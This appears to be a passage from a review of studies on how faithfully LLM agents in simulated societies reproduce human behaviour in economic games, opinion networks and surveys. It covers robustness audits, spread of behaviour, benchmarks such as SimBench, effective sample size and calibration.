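Bin Tareaf next changed one part of the set-up at a time to test whether the results still held. Representation-level changes give the agents the same information in a different form, such as a persona presented as a table instead of a sentence, the history of the game told as a story, or the two actions listed in the opposite order. Design-level changes alter what the agents know or how the simulation works, such as a selfish persona, labels that describe the actions as fair or exploitative, a shorter memory, a larger group, or an instruction to reason step by step.

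Representation-level changes, which alter form, shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while design-level changes, which alter content, did so in 56 of 111. It is reassuring that content matters more, since a selfish persona ought to change how an agent behaves. But some of the eight shifts are large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowers Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, forms a convention in 90 percent of runs when the persona is a sentence but in none when it is in a table. Ye and colleagues also found large effects of persona format. And some design-level changes look harmless. An instruction to reason step by step, which many researchers would consider neutral, takes Qwen3-8B from always cooperating to almost never doing so.

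The figure of 8 in 71 probably makes the agents look steadier than they are. Bin Tareaf counts a shift only if it is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and each altered version had just ten runs per model. The other 63 comparisons therefore show only that no shift was detected. Bin Tareaf does not apply the equivalence test needed here to show that behaviour stayed the same. These counts exclude the bargaining games and the 11–20 game, which had only two runs per altered version, too few for any test.

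### Following the payoffs or remembering the experiment

Larooij and Törnberg's worry that agents may reproduce published findings applies to all of these famous games. To test whether they do, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer rewarded. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. An agent that follows the payoffs should now reject any offer below 40, while one that reproduces the usual human result should reject offers below roughly a third of the total.

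The two accounts differ only for offers between about 30 and 40 points. Both predict rejection below that range and acceptance above it. In the original set-up, responders faced offers from another copy of the same model, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a version in which every model had to respond to a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, under both sets of payoffs.

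Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, sets its threshold correctly. It is also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. It rejects offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepts offers of 40 and above. Two models move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and two move it in the wrong direction. Three have no clear threshold under the new payoffs, including Qwen3-8B, which accepts every offer, even 10 when rejecting would have paid 40. Two others reject nearly every offer even in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays. The overall rejection rate would hide these differences, because a model that rejects everything would appear to be following the new payoffs.

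Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a memorised threshold is Qwen3-32B. It has no threshold in the ordinary game, but under the new payoffs it rejects offers up to 30 and accepts 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. This threshold is close to the human one, but it is also nearly the same as that of Qwen3-14B, which moves from 25 to 33 and which Bin Tareaf counts as responding partly to the payoffs. An agent that understands the incentive but calculates badly could also start accepting at about 33, so the location of the threshold can't show whether it was memorised.

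The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is more convincing. In the altered version, cooperating pays more in every round whatever the other player does, so a player gains nothing by defecting at the end. Qwen3-32B cooperates in all of the first nine rounds but defects in 32 percent of final rounds, probably because it is following the familiar pattern of the game. Bin Tareaf found this kind of final-round defection in three of ten models. The models' answers when asked whether they recognised an experiment did not predict their behaviour.

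The study corrected its own first conclusion about the naming game. Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the program can register one. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of them, which show that agents matched in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Although this looked like recall rather than negotiation, the setup could also explain it, because every agent had seen the ten names in the same order and the program recorded the first name whenever it could not read an agent's reply.

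Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but only after 75 to 129 meetings. They evidently share a preference for a particular name but also need some interaction to settle on it. Because Bin Tareaf changed the list and the treatment of unreadable replies together, the results don't show how much each contributed to the instant agreement. The wider dispute over whether such conventions emerge or come from training data involves other experiments, but this one shows that a detail of the program can easily be mistaken for a social phenomenon.

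Bin Tareaf also added a committed minority that always used a different name. In human groups, such a minority overturns the convention once it reaches 21 to 25 percent. Two models switched to the minority's name at 20 percent, and five needed 30 percent or more. Bin Tareaf counts all seven as outside the human range, which is strict for the two that switched at 20 percent, since they miss the range by at most one agent in a group of 24.

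### A ladder of claims

Bin Tareaf converts these results into a grade for each claim that someone might want to make.

| Tier | What a claim needs | Claims that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | It holds in the standard set-up for at least one model | All the others |
| 2, robust | Its direction also survives at least 80 percent of the changes to the set-up, in three or more model families, and altered payoffs do not reverse it | Conventions form |
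| 3, transferable | It also passes the equivalence test, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people | None |

The lowest level, "exploratory", is very easy to reach, because with twelve models some claim will nearly always hold for one of them. The label means little more than that someone has seen the effect once.

The only claim in the middle tier barely qualifies. It meets the requirement of three model families exactly, with Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, but the first two are successive generations from the same company. If they counted as one family, the claim would remain in Tier 1. The altered-payoff condition is also odd here. The altered naming game rewards agents for choosing different names, and the claim meets the condition because conventions form anyway. People who earned points for disagreeing would presumably stop agreeing, so the claim gets credit for agents ignoring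 their incentives.

Bin Tareaf deposited the margins and main outcomes before the first run, but the ladder was not part of that plan, so it is best read as a proposal for how to grade claims. The ladder's details matter little to the verdict that nothing is transferable, because most outcomes already fail the simple comparison with people.

### Do the frontier models of 2026 do better?

Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. The results therefore can't show how leading models behave. Other studies from 2026 suggest that leading models behave differently, but not reliably more like humans.

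Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Several models, including GPT-5.4 at 48 percent, fell within the 20 to 50 percent range that all of Bin Tareaf's models missed. However, the most capable models played against fixed programs, such as one that always defects, and only once in each combination. A model that copies its opponent's last move would cooperate about half the time if half its opponents were cooperative, so an average in the human range may reflect the choice of opponents more than the model.

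The last round is more informative because the players know when it comes. People still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 starts at almost 100 percent and is still well above the human range in round ten, at 57 percent. Gemini 3 Pro stays above 54 percent through round nine and then drops to zero, below the human range. Gemini's drop could come from calculating its own best payoff, or from recalling the textbook pattern, which Qwen3-32B produced even when there was nothing to gain from it. Only a version of the game with altered payoffs could distinguish these explanations.

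*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with thousands of people who had played economic games on the MobLab platform, also using the Wasserstein distance, on a scale from 0 to 100. For first-round contributions to a public good, where Bin Tareaf's small models did best on average, the distance was 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37.2 for Claude Opus 5. For comparison, resampling the human answers gives an average distance of about 2 across the games. In the dictator game all three models had the same distance, 25.8, which suggests that they all gave the same answer every time. Across nine tasks, including surveys, the answers of the leading general-purpose models had 53 to 70 percent of the human spread. Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, reached 93 percent but predicted individuals poorly.

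Some of the missing variety may come from the way a language model gives its answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested decision models, a new type of model that assigns a probability to each available option instead of writing text. In five economic games, the four best decision models came significantly closer to the distribution of human answers than language models in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at matching the most common human answer. Decision models look more promising for a simulated society that needs a realistic mixture of people, but the study tested them on separate decisions, not in groups that interact over time.

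*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models under conditions closer to those human participants experience. Four models that can process images took ten experiments in a web browser, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had to read the screen and click in time. The paper scored separately whether a model finished, how well it performed, and whether its data showed patterns typical of people, such as returning cooperation for cooperation. Many sessions were not completed, and those that were showed some of the human patterns but not others. The scoring is more lenient than an equivalence test because a model gets full marks for a significant effect in the human direction, whatever its size.

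The small models did worst in the part of SILICA where several copies play one another for ten rounds and their contributions should fall. None of these studies of frontier models repeats that test. Huang and colleagues come closest, with a task in which the model sees a real person's earlier rounds and predicts the next choice. The best model was still off by an average of 17.7 points out of 100, and it was continuing a human history rather than one that agents had made.

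## Can the totals match while the individuals do not?

Most of SILICA's models missed the human averages. Even a simulation that matches them can misrepresent the society, because a group's behavior depends on how its members differ.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic illustration in 1978. Each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have joined. If everyone has a threshold of 50, nobody joins, even though the average threshold is almost the same (50 instead of 49.5).

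This can happen even when the agents are not identical. Suppose the thresholds in the first crowd keep their average but only 60 percent of their spread, roughly the share that Huang and colleagues found in the answers of leading models. The thresholds then run from about 20 to about 79, so nobody has a threshold of 0 and nobody starts the riot. Matching the spread as well may not be enough. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the average rises by 0.01 and the spread barely changes, but the riot stops at one person.

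### A human experiment replayed with agents

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents could match people's overall cooperation without matching how individuals behave. They had the agents replay a large prisoner's dilemma experiment that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had run with people. Players sit on a network and play only with their neighbours. One network is a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other is an irregular network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours. A cooperator earns 7 points from each neighbour who cooperates, and a defector earns 10. Neither earns anything from a neighbour who defects. Theorists had expected more cooperation on irregular networks,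 but people cooperated at similar rates on both.

In the replay, an agent took each person's place. It saw what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round, then chose again. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that they cooperated at very different rates. They continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average came closest to the human one. Since they selected the model partly for this match, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They also ran a control that reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round, in the same order as in the human experiment.

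| Network | People: average cooperation (standard deviation) | Agents: average cooperation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In aggregate, the agents look fairly human. Their cooperation falls in the early rounds and then levels off, and the two fixed networks end with similar cooperation rates. The average rates differ from the human ones by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is a loose match, since on the lattice the agents cooperate about a fifth less often than people.

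The individual agents behaved much less like people. Some people cooperated in most rounds and others hardly ever, but in three of the four conditions the agents clustered tightly around their average. The agents were all copies of one model, so on the lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, only chance and the neighbours' choices could make them differ. On the irregular network they also had different positions, which may be why they varied almost as much as people there. People varied as much on the lattice as on the irregular network, so their differences must have come largely from the people themselves. Prompts that described the agents as high-school students, or gave them a gender, made little difference.

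One of the study's comparisons is less convincing. On the irregular network, the Wasserstein distance between the agents' cooperation rates and the human ones is 0.091. For hypothetical players who all toss the same biased coin, it is 0.074, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents lack human variety. But this distance cannot be smaller than the difference between the two averages, which for the agents is also 0.091. The coin's bias is set to match the human average. The agents' distance therefore reflects their lower average rather than a lack of variety.

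The stricter test is how players respond to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly as more neighbours cooperated in the previous round, with one line for players who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. The agents' responses were often steeper. On the lattice, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people, and the chance that agents that had just cooperated would do so again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points.

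It may seem odd that such different responses can add up to a similar total. Leave the neighbours aside, and let p be the chance that a player who has just cooperated does so again and q the chance that a player who has just defected switches to cooperation. The share of cooperators then settles at

q / (1 − p + q).

The share is 36 percent in a group where p is 0.65 and q is 0.20, and also in a group where p is 0.25 and q is 0.43. If an appeal persuades everyone to cooperate once, 65 percent of the first group will cooperate in the next round, but only 25 percent of the second. Nobody could predict this difference from the totals alone.

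Adding noise helps a little. Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so the researchers had a fifth of the simulated players choose by coin toss. On the lattice, the error after cooperation fell from 39 to 25 percentage points, and round-to-round changes followed the human ones more closely. The agents' rule for responding to neighbours still differed from the human one. Coin tosses increase the variation between players, but they don't add the structured variation that *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says a model should reproduce, meaning differences between people that follow the patterns a theory predicts.

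### The average persona

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Wu, Peng and colleagues argue that limited variation is a general weakness of language models. They say that a model tends to act as an "average persona", giving a population's typical answer and leaving out the variation around it. Because a hundred different personas can still produce much the same behaviour, Wu, Peng and colleagues want researchers to measure variety in what agents do rather than in their descriptions.

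Their framework tests whether a simulation's average and spread match those of the human group. It focuses on two cases in which the spread is too small. In the first, the average is about right. For example, in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average, GPT-4 favours 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chooses other numbers far less often than they do. A researcher could use this result to claim that players favour certain numbers, but not to estimate how many players choose each one. Explaining why a particular agent did something is riskier still. In the second case, the average is also wrong, and the simulation may not support any reliable conclusions about the human group.

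Too little spread can also distort a comparison even when every average is correct. Psychologists often report the effect of a treatment as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A difference of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2 gives d = 0.5. If simulated people have half that spread, the same difference gives d = 1. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, found average errors in d of 1.25 to 3.9 for the general-purpose models they tested, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. Their own model, Chiron, trained partly on artificial respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads of published experiments, had an error of 0.22. So training can correct much of the problem, at least for simulated people who answer questions separately.

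To see whether researchers check for it, Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that were highly cited or came from leading conferences. They first judged how much each study's question depended on differences between agents. Questions about inequality and polarisation, for example, depend heavily on these differences, while questions about which way average opinion moves may not.

| Dependence on differences between agents | Studies | Compared with human evidence | Checked the spread | Found less spread than among people |
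|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 9 | 7 |

All 14 studies with a human comparison checked the average, but only nine checked the spread. Seven of those nine found too little spread, and one of the other two never compared its spread directly with human data. Still, 18 of the 21 studies were careful to claim only qualitative patterns.

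Wu and colleagues add that low spread appeared with many kinds of personas, several models, various sampling temperatures and populations from two agents to about a million. They conclude that the low spread comes more from the models than from the design of the simulations. That is plausible, but nine studies that differ in many ways at once can't show which design choices help.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Wu and colleagues mainly blame the way language models learn from text, which favours common expressions over rare ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would produce rare opinions as often as they occur in that text. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) blame instruction tuning, a later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant by training it towards preferred answers.

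### Scoring a whole distribution

SimBench is the main benchmark for how well models predict the answers of groups. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a description of a group and a question, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score is

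S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)),

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and "uniform" means an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and equal shares score 0.

Suppose a question has two options and a model predicts that everyone will choose the first. If 90 percent of people do, the model's distance is 0.1 and that of equal shares is 0.4, so the model scores 75. If only 60 percent do, the distances are 0.4 and 0.1, and the model scores −300. The average persona does well when people agree and very badly when they don't. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by an average over the whole dataset, which makes the extremes milder.)

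The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The leading models did best on opinion surveys and worse on choices, such as which gamble to take. On tests of Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, they often did worse than a guess that every answer is equally common. They also scored lower on questions about particular groups, especially those defined by religious practice, though Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups disagree.

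A comparison of thirteen models before and after instruction tuning supports the training explanation. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as human answers became more varied, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions. A statistical decomposition splits the effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following the task better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied output, so tuning helps on balance.

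The comparison is inexact because Hu and colleagues measured the untuned and tuned models differently. They took the untuned models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages, because the tuned models did much better that way. Agents in simulated societies choose answers instead of forecasting percentages, so a tuned model may correctly forecast that a group is split 60 to 40 and still produce agents that nearly all choose the same side.

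Better models may not solve the problem. In SimBench, larger models did better, but longer reasoning brought no meaningful benefit. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the behaviour of real users, but two 8-billion-parameter models trained specifically as simulators did about as well as the best proprietary ones.

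### Predicting what one person will write

A simulation can match the distribution of answers perfectly and still assign those answers to the wrong people. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranks second of 20 at matching distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks eleventh at matching distributions and fourth at predicting individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two models further on behavioural data, the match with distributions improved by 46 to 63 percent, but the prediction of individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent.

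Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, test how well models predict what individual users write, using a task called conditioned comment prediction. A model sees a post or news article and tries to reproduce a particular user's reply. It may also receive up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a biography that another model wrote from those replies, both, or neither. An embedding model then turns the generated reply and the real one into lists of numbers, and the researchers measure the distance between the lists. A distance near 0 indicates that the replies are similar in meaning.

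| What Llama-3.1-8B received (English) | Distance before further training | Distance after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Schwager and colleagues conclude that real behaviour is a better guide than a written persona. Without further training, the model with only a biography wrote replies almost five times too long. Judging by the right-hand column, though, the model seems to learn little about the person and to improve mostly by learning what online comments are like in general. After training on other users' replies, a model given no information about the user does as well as an untrained one given the biography and all the earlier replies.

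The measure is also crude. In the published examples, two similar messages of condolence are 0.29 apart, while "LOL" and a sarcastic sentence about make-believe are only 0.26 apart. People might answer the same post differently on another day, so nobody knows how low the distance could go. The study used only models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. In Luxembourgish, further training gave replies the right length but moved their meaning further from what users had written.

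### Questions that need only averages

Some studies do not need realistic individuals. Wu and colleagues list four kinds of question that researchers can study with similar agents: whether a system can reach a certain state, such as a market in which supply meets demand; which way average behaviour moves; what follows mainly from the structure of a network; and whether a pattern appears even under simplified conditions, as segregation does in Schelling's model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise accept that matching totals may be informative to someone who only wants to forecast a total under conditions close to those already tested. Studies of inequality, polarisation, tipping points, minority influence and outcomes that depend on who acts first require realistic differences between agents.

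The reply is sound, but it is a weaker defence than it seems. Wu and colleagues point out that when agents behave alike, a modeller can often calculate the collective result without a simulation. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the question could still be answered if every agent were replaced by the population average. To apply it, a researcher must already know whether differences between agents matter, which isn't always obvious. In Granovetter's example, whether a riot can start in a crowd depends on a single person, even though the question seems to be about whether a state is possible. A researcher who is unsure can vary the spread of the agents' behaviour and see whether the collective result changes.

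## How much do results depend on wording, design and chance?

Ye and colleagues varied details that should not affect the results, such as the layout of a persona, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a simulated social network. They ran every condition 30 times, mainly with GPT-5.2, and repeated the tests with three other models.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues gave every agent in the prisoner's dilemma the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, and adjusts strategy to gain an advantage. They wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 percent of rounds with the prose version and 23 percent with the list.

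In May 2026, Ye and colleagues put this difference at 76 percentage points. Their fuller study from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, puts it at 75 and gives results for each model.

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list (points) | Change in cooperation, prose to table (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
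| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The prose and the list differ slightly in wording as well as layout, because the list gives competitiveness its own line. But apart from the table's row labels, the list and the table contain the same four phrases, and GPT-5.2 still cooperates 74 points more often with the table. DeepSeek barely reacts to the list, so a researcher who used only that model would have thought the format made little difference.

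How the format affects GPT-5.2's cooperation also depends on the opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, the agent with the table earned 2 points a round more than the agent with the prose. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The agent with the table must therefore have defected in practically every round, while the agent with the prose cooperated in practically every round. Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other 97 percent of the time.

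Interaction between agents can also enlarge the effect of a format. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points when it played four fixed programs. A likely reason is that three of the four programs ignore what the agent does, whereas another agent can retaliate. Interaction also enlarged the effect in Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by 9 points in DeepSeek.

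Other changes to the text mattered less. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often when the instructions described the choices as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player. Presenting the history of the game as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, changed its cooperation rate by at most 6 points.

### Who is connected to whom

The second simulation has 100 agents on a social network, each with a fixed opinion about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, active agents see their neighbours' recent posts and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The simulation can show whether agents mostly interact with their own side, but not whether they become more extreme, because their opinions never change.

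Ye and colleagues measured the share of replies and reposts that stay within one side. They also measured assortativity, which corrects this share for chance:

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

The expected share is the share that would result if agents ignored one another's opinions. An assortativity of 0 therefore means random mixing, and 1 means the sides never interact.

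They first varied homophily, the tendency of connected agents to hold similar opinions, while keeping each agent's number of connections the same.

| Homophily of the starting network | Assortativity of interactions | Share within one side |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.142 | 0.462 |
| Medium | 0.247 | 0.542 |
| High | 0.287 | 0.538 |

Ye and colleagues treat a share above one half as a sign of an echo chamber, so they find one only in the second and third networks. But assortativity is positive in all three, which means agents favoured their own side even in the first. Whether that network contains an echo chamber depends on the cut-off.

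Next they changed which agents occupied the hubs, the positions with the most connections. The share within one side was 0.69 when opponents of regulation held the hubs and 0.76 when supporters did, while assortativity did not change detectably. All these networks had medium homophily, yet their shares are far above the 0.54 in the table. Some other part of how the networks were built apparently matters more than either feature they tested.

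It is reasonable for the starting connections to affect who talks to whom. It is harder to defend what happened in the October study when the team rewrote the agents' personas from a list into prose. GPT-5.2's assortativity fell by 0.194, which is more than the whole difference between low and high homophily in the table. The agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions but often replied to or reposted different people. (The list gave each opinion as a number with a key and the prose put it into words, so the change went a little beyond layout.)

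The two studies also differ on which settings matter. In May, GPT-5.2's results changed when the feed showed ten posts instead of five, but not when agents were active more often or remembered more rounds. The May study did not correct for the number of tests, so the feed result may have been due to chance. In October, feed size had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2, while more frequent activity had a clear one, and longer memory affected the other three models. Findings that a setting makes no difference therefore need replication too.

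### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), a checklist of thirteen things to vary. Eight concern the design: the model, the persona's content, the agent's beliefs and reasoning, its memory, the rules of interaction, any intervention, the environment, and the population's size and make-up. The other five concern representation: the format of a text, the order and placement of instructions, their wording, how the history appears, and the order in which otherwise identical interactions take place.

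An accompanying audit card has five steps. Researchers state the claim, choose the changes to test, judging whether each is relevant to the claim, and set in advance the criteria for the claim to survive. They then report the size of every effect and limit the claim to what survived. If a relevant change alters the result, the claim holds only under certain conditions, as with homophily and echo chambers. If an irrelevant change alters it, the result depends on the implementation, which is what Ye and colleagues conclude about GPT-5.2's cooperation. A claim can also be judged robust or inconclusive.

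How much testing a claim needs depends on its type. An exploratory claim, for example that a certain dynamic can occur, needs only modest checks that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, for example that homophily causes polarisation, also requires varying the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the outcome measure. Policy claims need the strongest audits because officials may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast. Claims of any type need more testing when the simulation is more open-ended or the stakes are higher.

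The principle is sound, but Ye and colleagues attach no numbers to it, whereas Bin Tareaf's ladder requires a robust claim to survive 80 percent of changes in three model families. The audit card also leaves researchers to decide which changes preserve meaning, which is easy to get wrong. For example, one of the supposedly equivalent descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma calls defecting the riskier choice, although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing.

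Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should test the changes most likely to undermine their particular claim and list the changes they did not test. This is their reply to the objection that full audits would be too expensive for small laboratories.

### Settings that work together

Testing one change at a time keeps an audit manageable. Thirteen changes plus a baseline make 14 conditions, or 420 runs at 30 runs per condition, whereas testing every combination would take 8,192 conditions. But a setting that has little effect in one simulation may still change the results of another.

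*The Silicon Society Cookbook* looked for such interactions by randomly varying seven settings of a simulated social network over 595 runs. Each run had between 64 and 4,096 agents, who answered regular opinion polls on divisive questions. The choice of language model had the largest effect on how agreement within the group changed, but it explained only 9 percent of the variation between runs. The rest came from other settings, combinations of settings and chance. Some of the model's apparent effect may come from the questions, since the models started from different levels of agreement on them.

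One setting determined whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers. In simulations with Qwen2.5, agreement fell by 0.107 when they couldn't and by only 0.004 when they could. With Minitaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, it fell by 0.095 either way. A researcher who tested only Minitaur would have concluded that the setting didn't matter. Seeing their answers also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in populations of 1,024 or more, so a small pilot study would have missed this effect.

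In another setting, the most connected agent posted biased news, with no measurable effect on opinions. The study tried only one such agent and did not test whether its effect was small enough to ignore, so the result does not show that influential accounts are harmless.

### How many observations is a society?

A run with 30 agents may seem to provide 30 observations. But if one early message sways the whole group, all 30 answers reflect it, and another run might have gone the other way. Suppose that each answer has variance σ² and that any two answers from the same run have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n answers is then

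(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent answers, it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 30 agents with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. A thousand agents would still count as about two, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. Ten separate runs of 30 agents would count as about 19.

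Agents' answers can be correlated even if the agents never interact, because they come from the same model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. More runs cannot remove this dependence. Thirty runs of GPT-5.2 provide good evidence about GPT-5.2, but they count as only one sample for a claim about language models in general.

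Discussion can make agents' answers more correlated. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 copies of a small model work on difficult arithmetic problems. The correlation between answers was 0.51 before the agents saw one another's answers and 0.78 afterwards. Thirty debating agents produced about as much variety as two independent ones, while thirty agents that each reviewed only their own answer produced about as much as six. These problems have right answers, though, so some of the agreement comes from agents getting them right.

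Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects identical agents. In each run, eight copies of one Qwen3 model served on a committee that had to divide a budget. The copies differed only in which of two private briefings they received. Agents with the same briefing talked in pairs for 30 rounds in one condition, and no agents talked in another. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget, and Zheng and colleagues added up the changes on its five traits.

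| Condition | Average change, community grants | Average change, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and private reasoning | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Agents that had talked changed significantly more than agents that had only read the briefing, but the difference was small, at 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The middle row shows agents that wrote about the budget on their own for the same number of rounds. They showed about three quarters of this effect, and their difference from the talking agents was not statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from producing a long history of text, with or without a partner.

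Interaction can change agents without making them correlated, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it destroys independence. They estimated the correlation between agents in the same run at −0.08 and 0.03 with conversation, and 0.13 and 0.04 without. These values are far below the 0.5 in the worked example, and eight talking agents were still equivalent to at least six independent agents. The estimates could miss some dependence because the agents talked only within two separate groups of four and the measure ignores the direction of a change.

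Their advice to treat the run as the unit of analysis is still right. The correlation will vary by outcome, and a researcher cannot estimate it from a single run.

### A simulation as a sample

*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at ICML 2026, takes the treatment of chance further. Researchers usually report the strategies that agents chose as though they had measured them directly. The paper treats a simulation instead as an approximate way of drawing samples from

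p(θ | E, c),

where θ describes the population (for example, the share of agents that follow each strategy), E is the environment and c is the way the prompts are set up. In Bayesian statistics, such a distribution is called a posterior. It combines what one assumed beforehand, the prior, with the evidence.

The paper illustrates the idea with a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mix of strategies is known. The observed mix was 0.21 away from the true one in total variation distance after one round, and only 0.008 away after 100 rounds. At a temperature of 3, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common, the results settled just as firmly, but 0.057 away from the true mix. For example, if a model would cooperate with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 makes the probabilities of cooperating and not cooperating proportional to √0.8 and √0.2, so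 cooperation becomes 67 percent likely. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the 67 percent, but would not recover the original 80 percent.

The paper recommends simulation-based calibration to detect such errors. A researcher repeatedly draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, produces a set of estimates from the data, and records where the true value ranks among them. If the procedure works, every rank is equally likely. A chi-squared statistic measures how uneven the ranks are, and in this test anything above 16.92 signals a problem. The correctly calibrated simulation scored between 5.2 and 9.9, and the one with the wrong temperature scored over 1,500.

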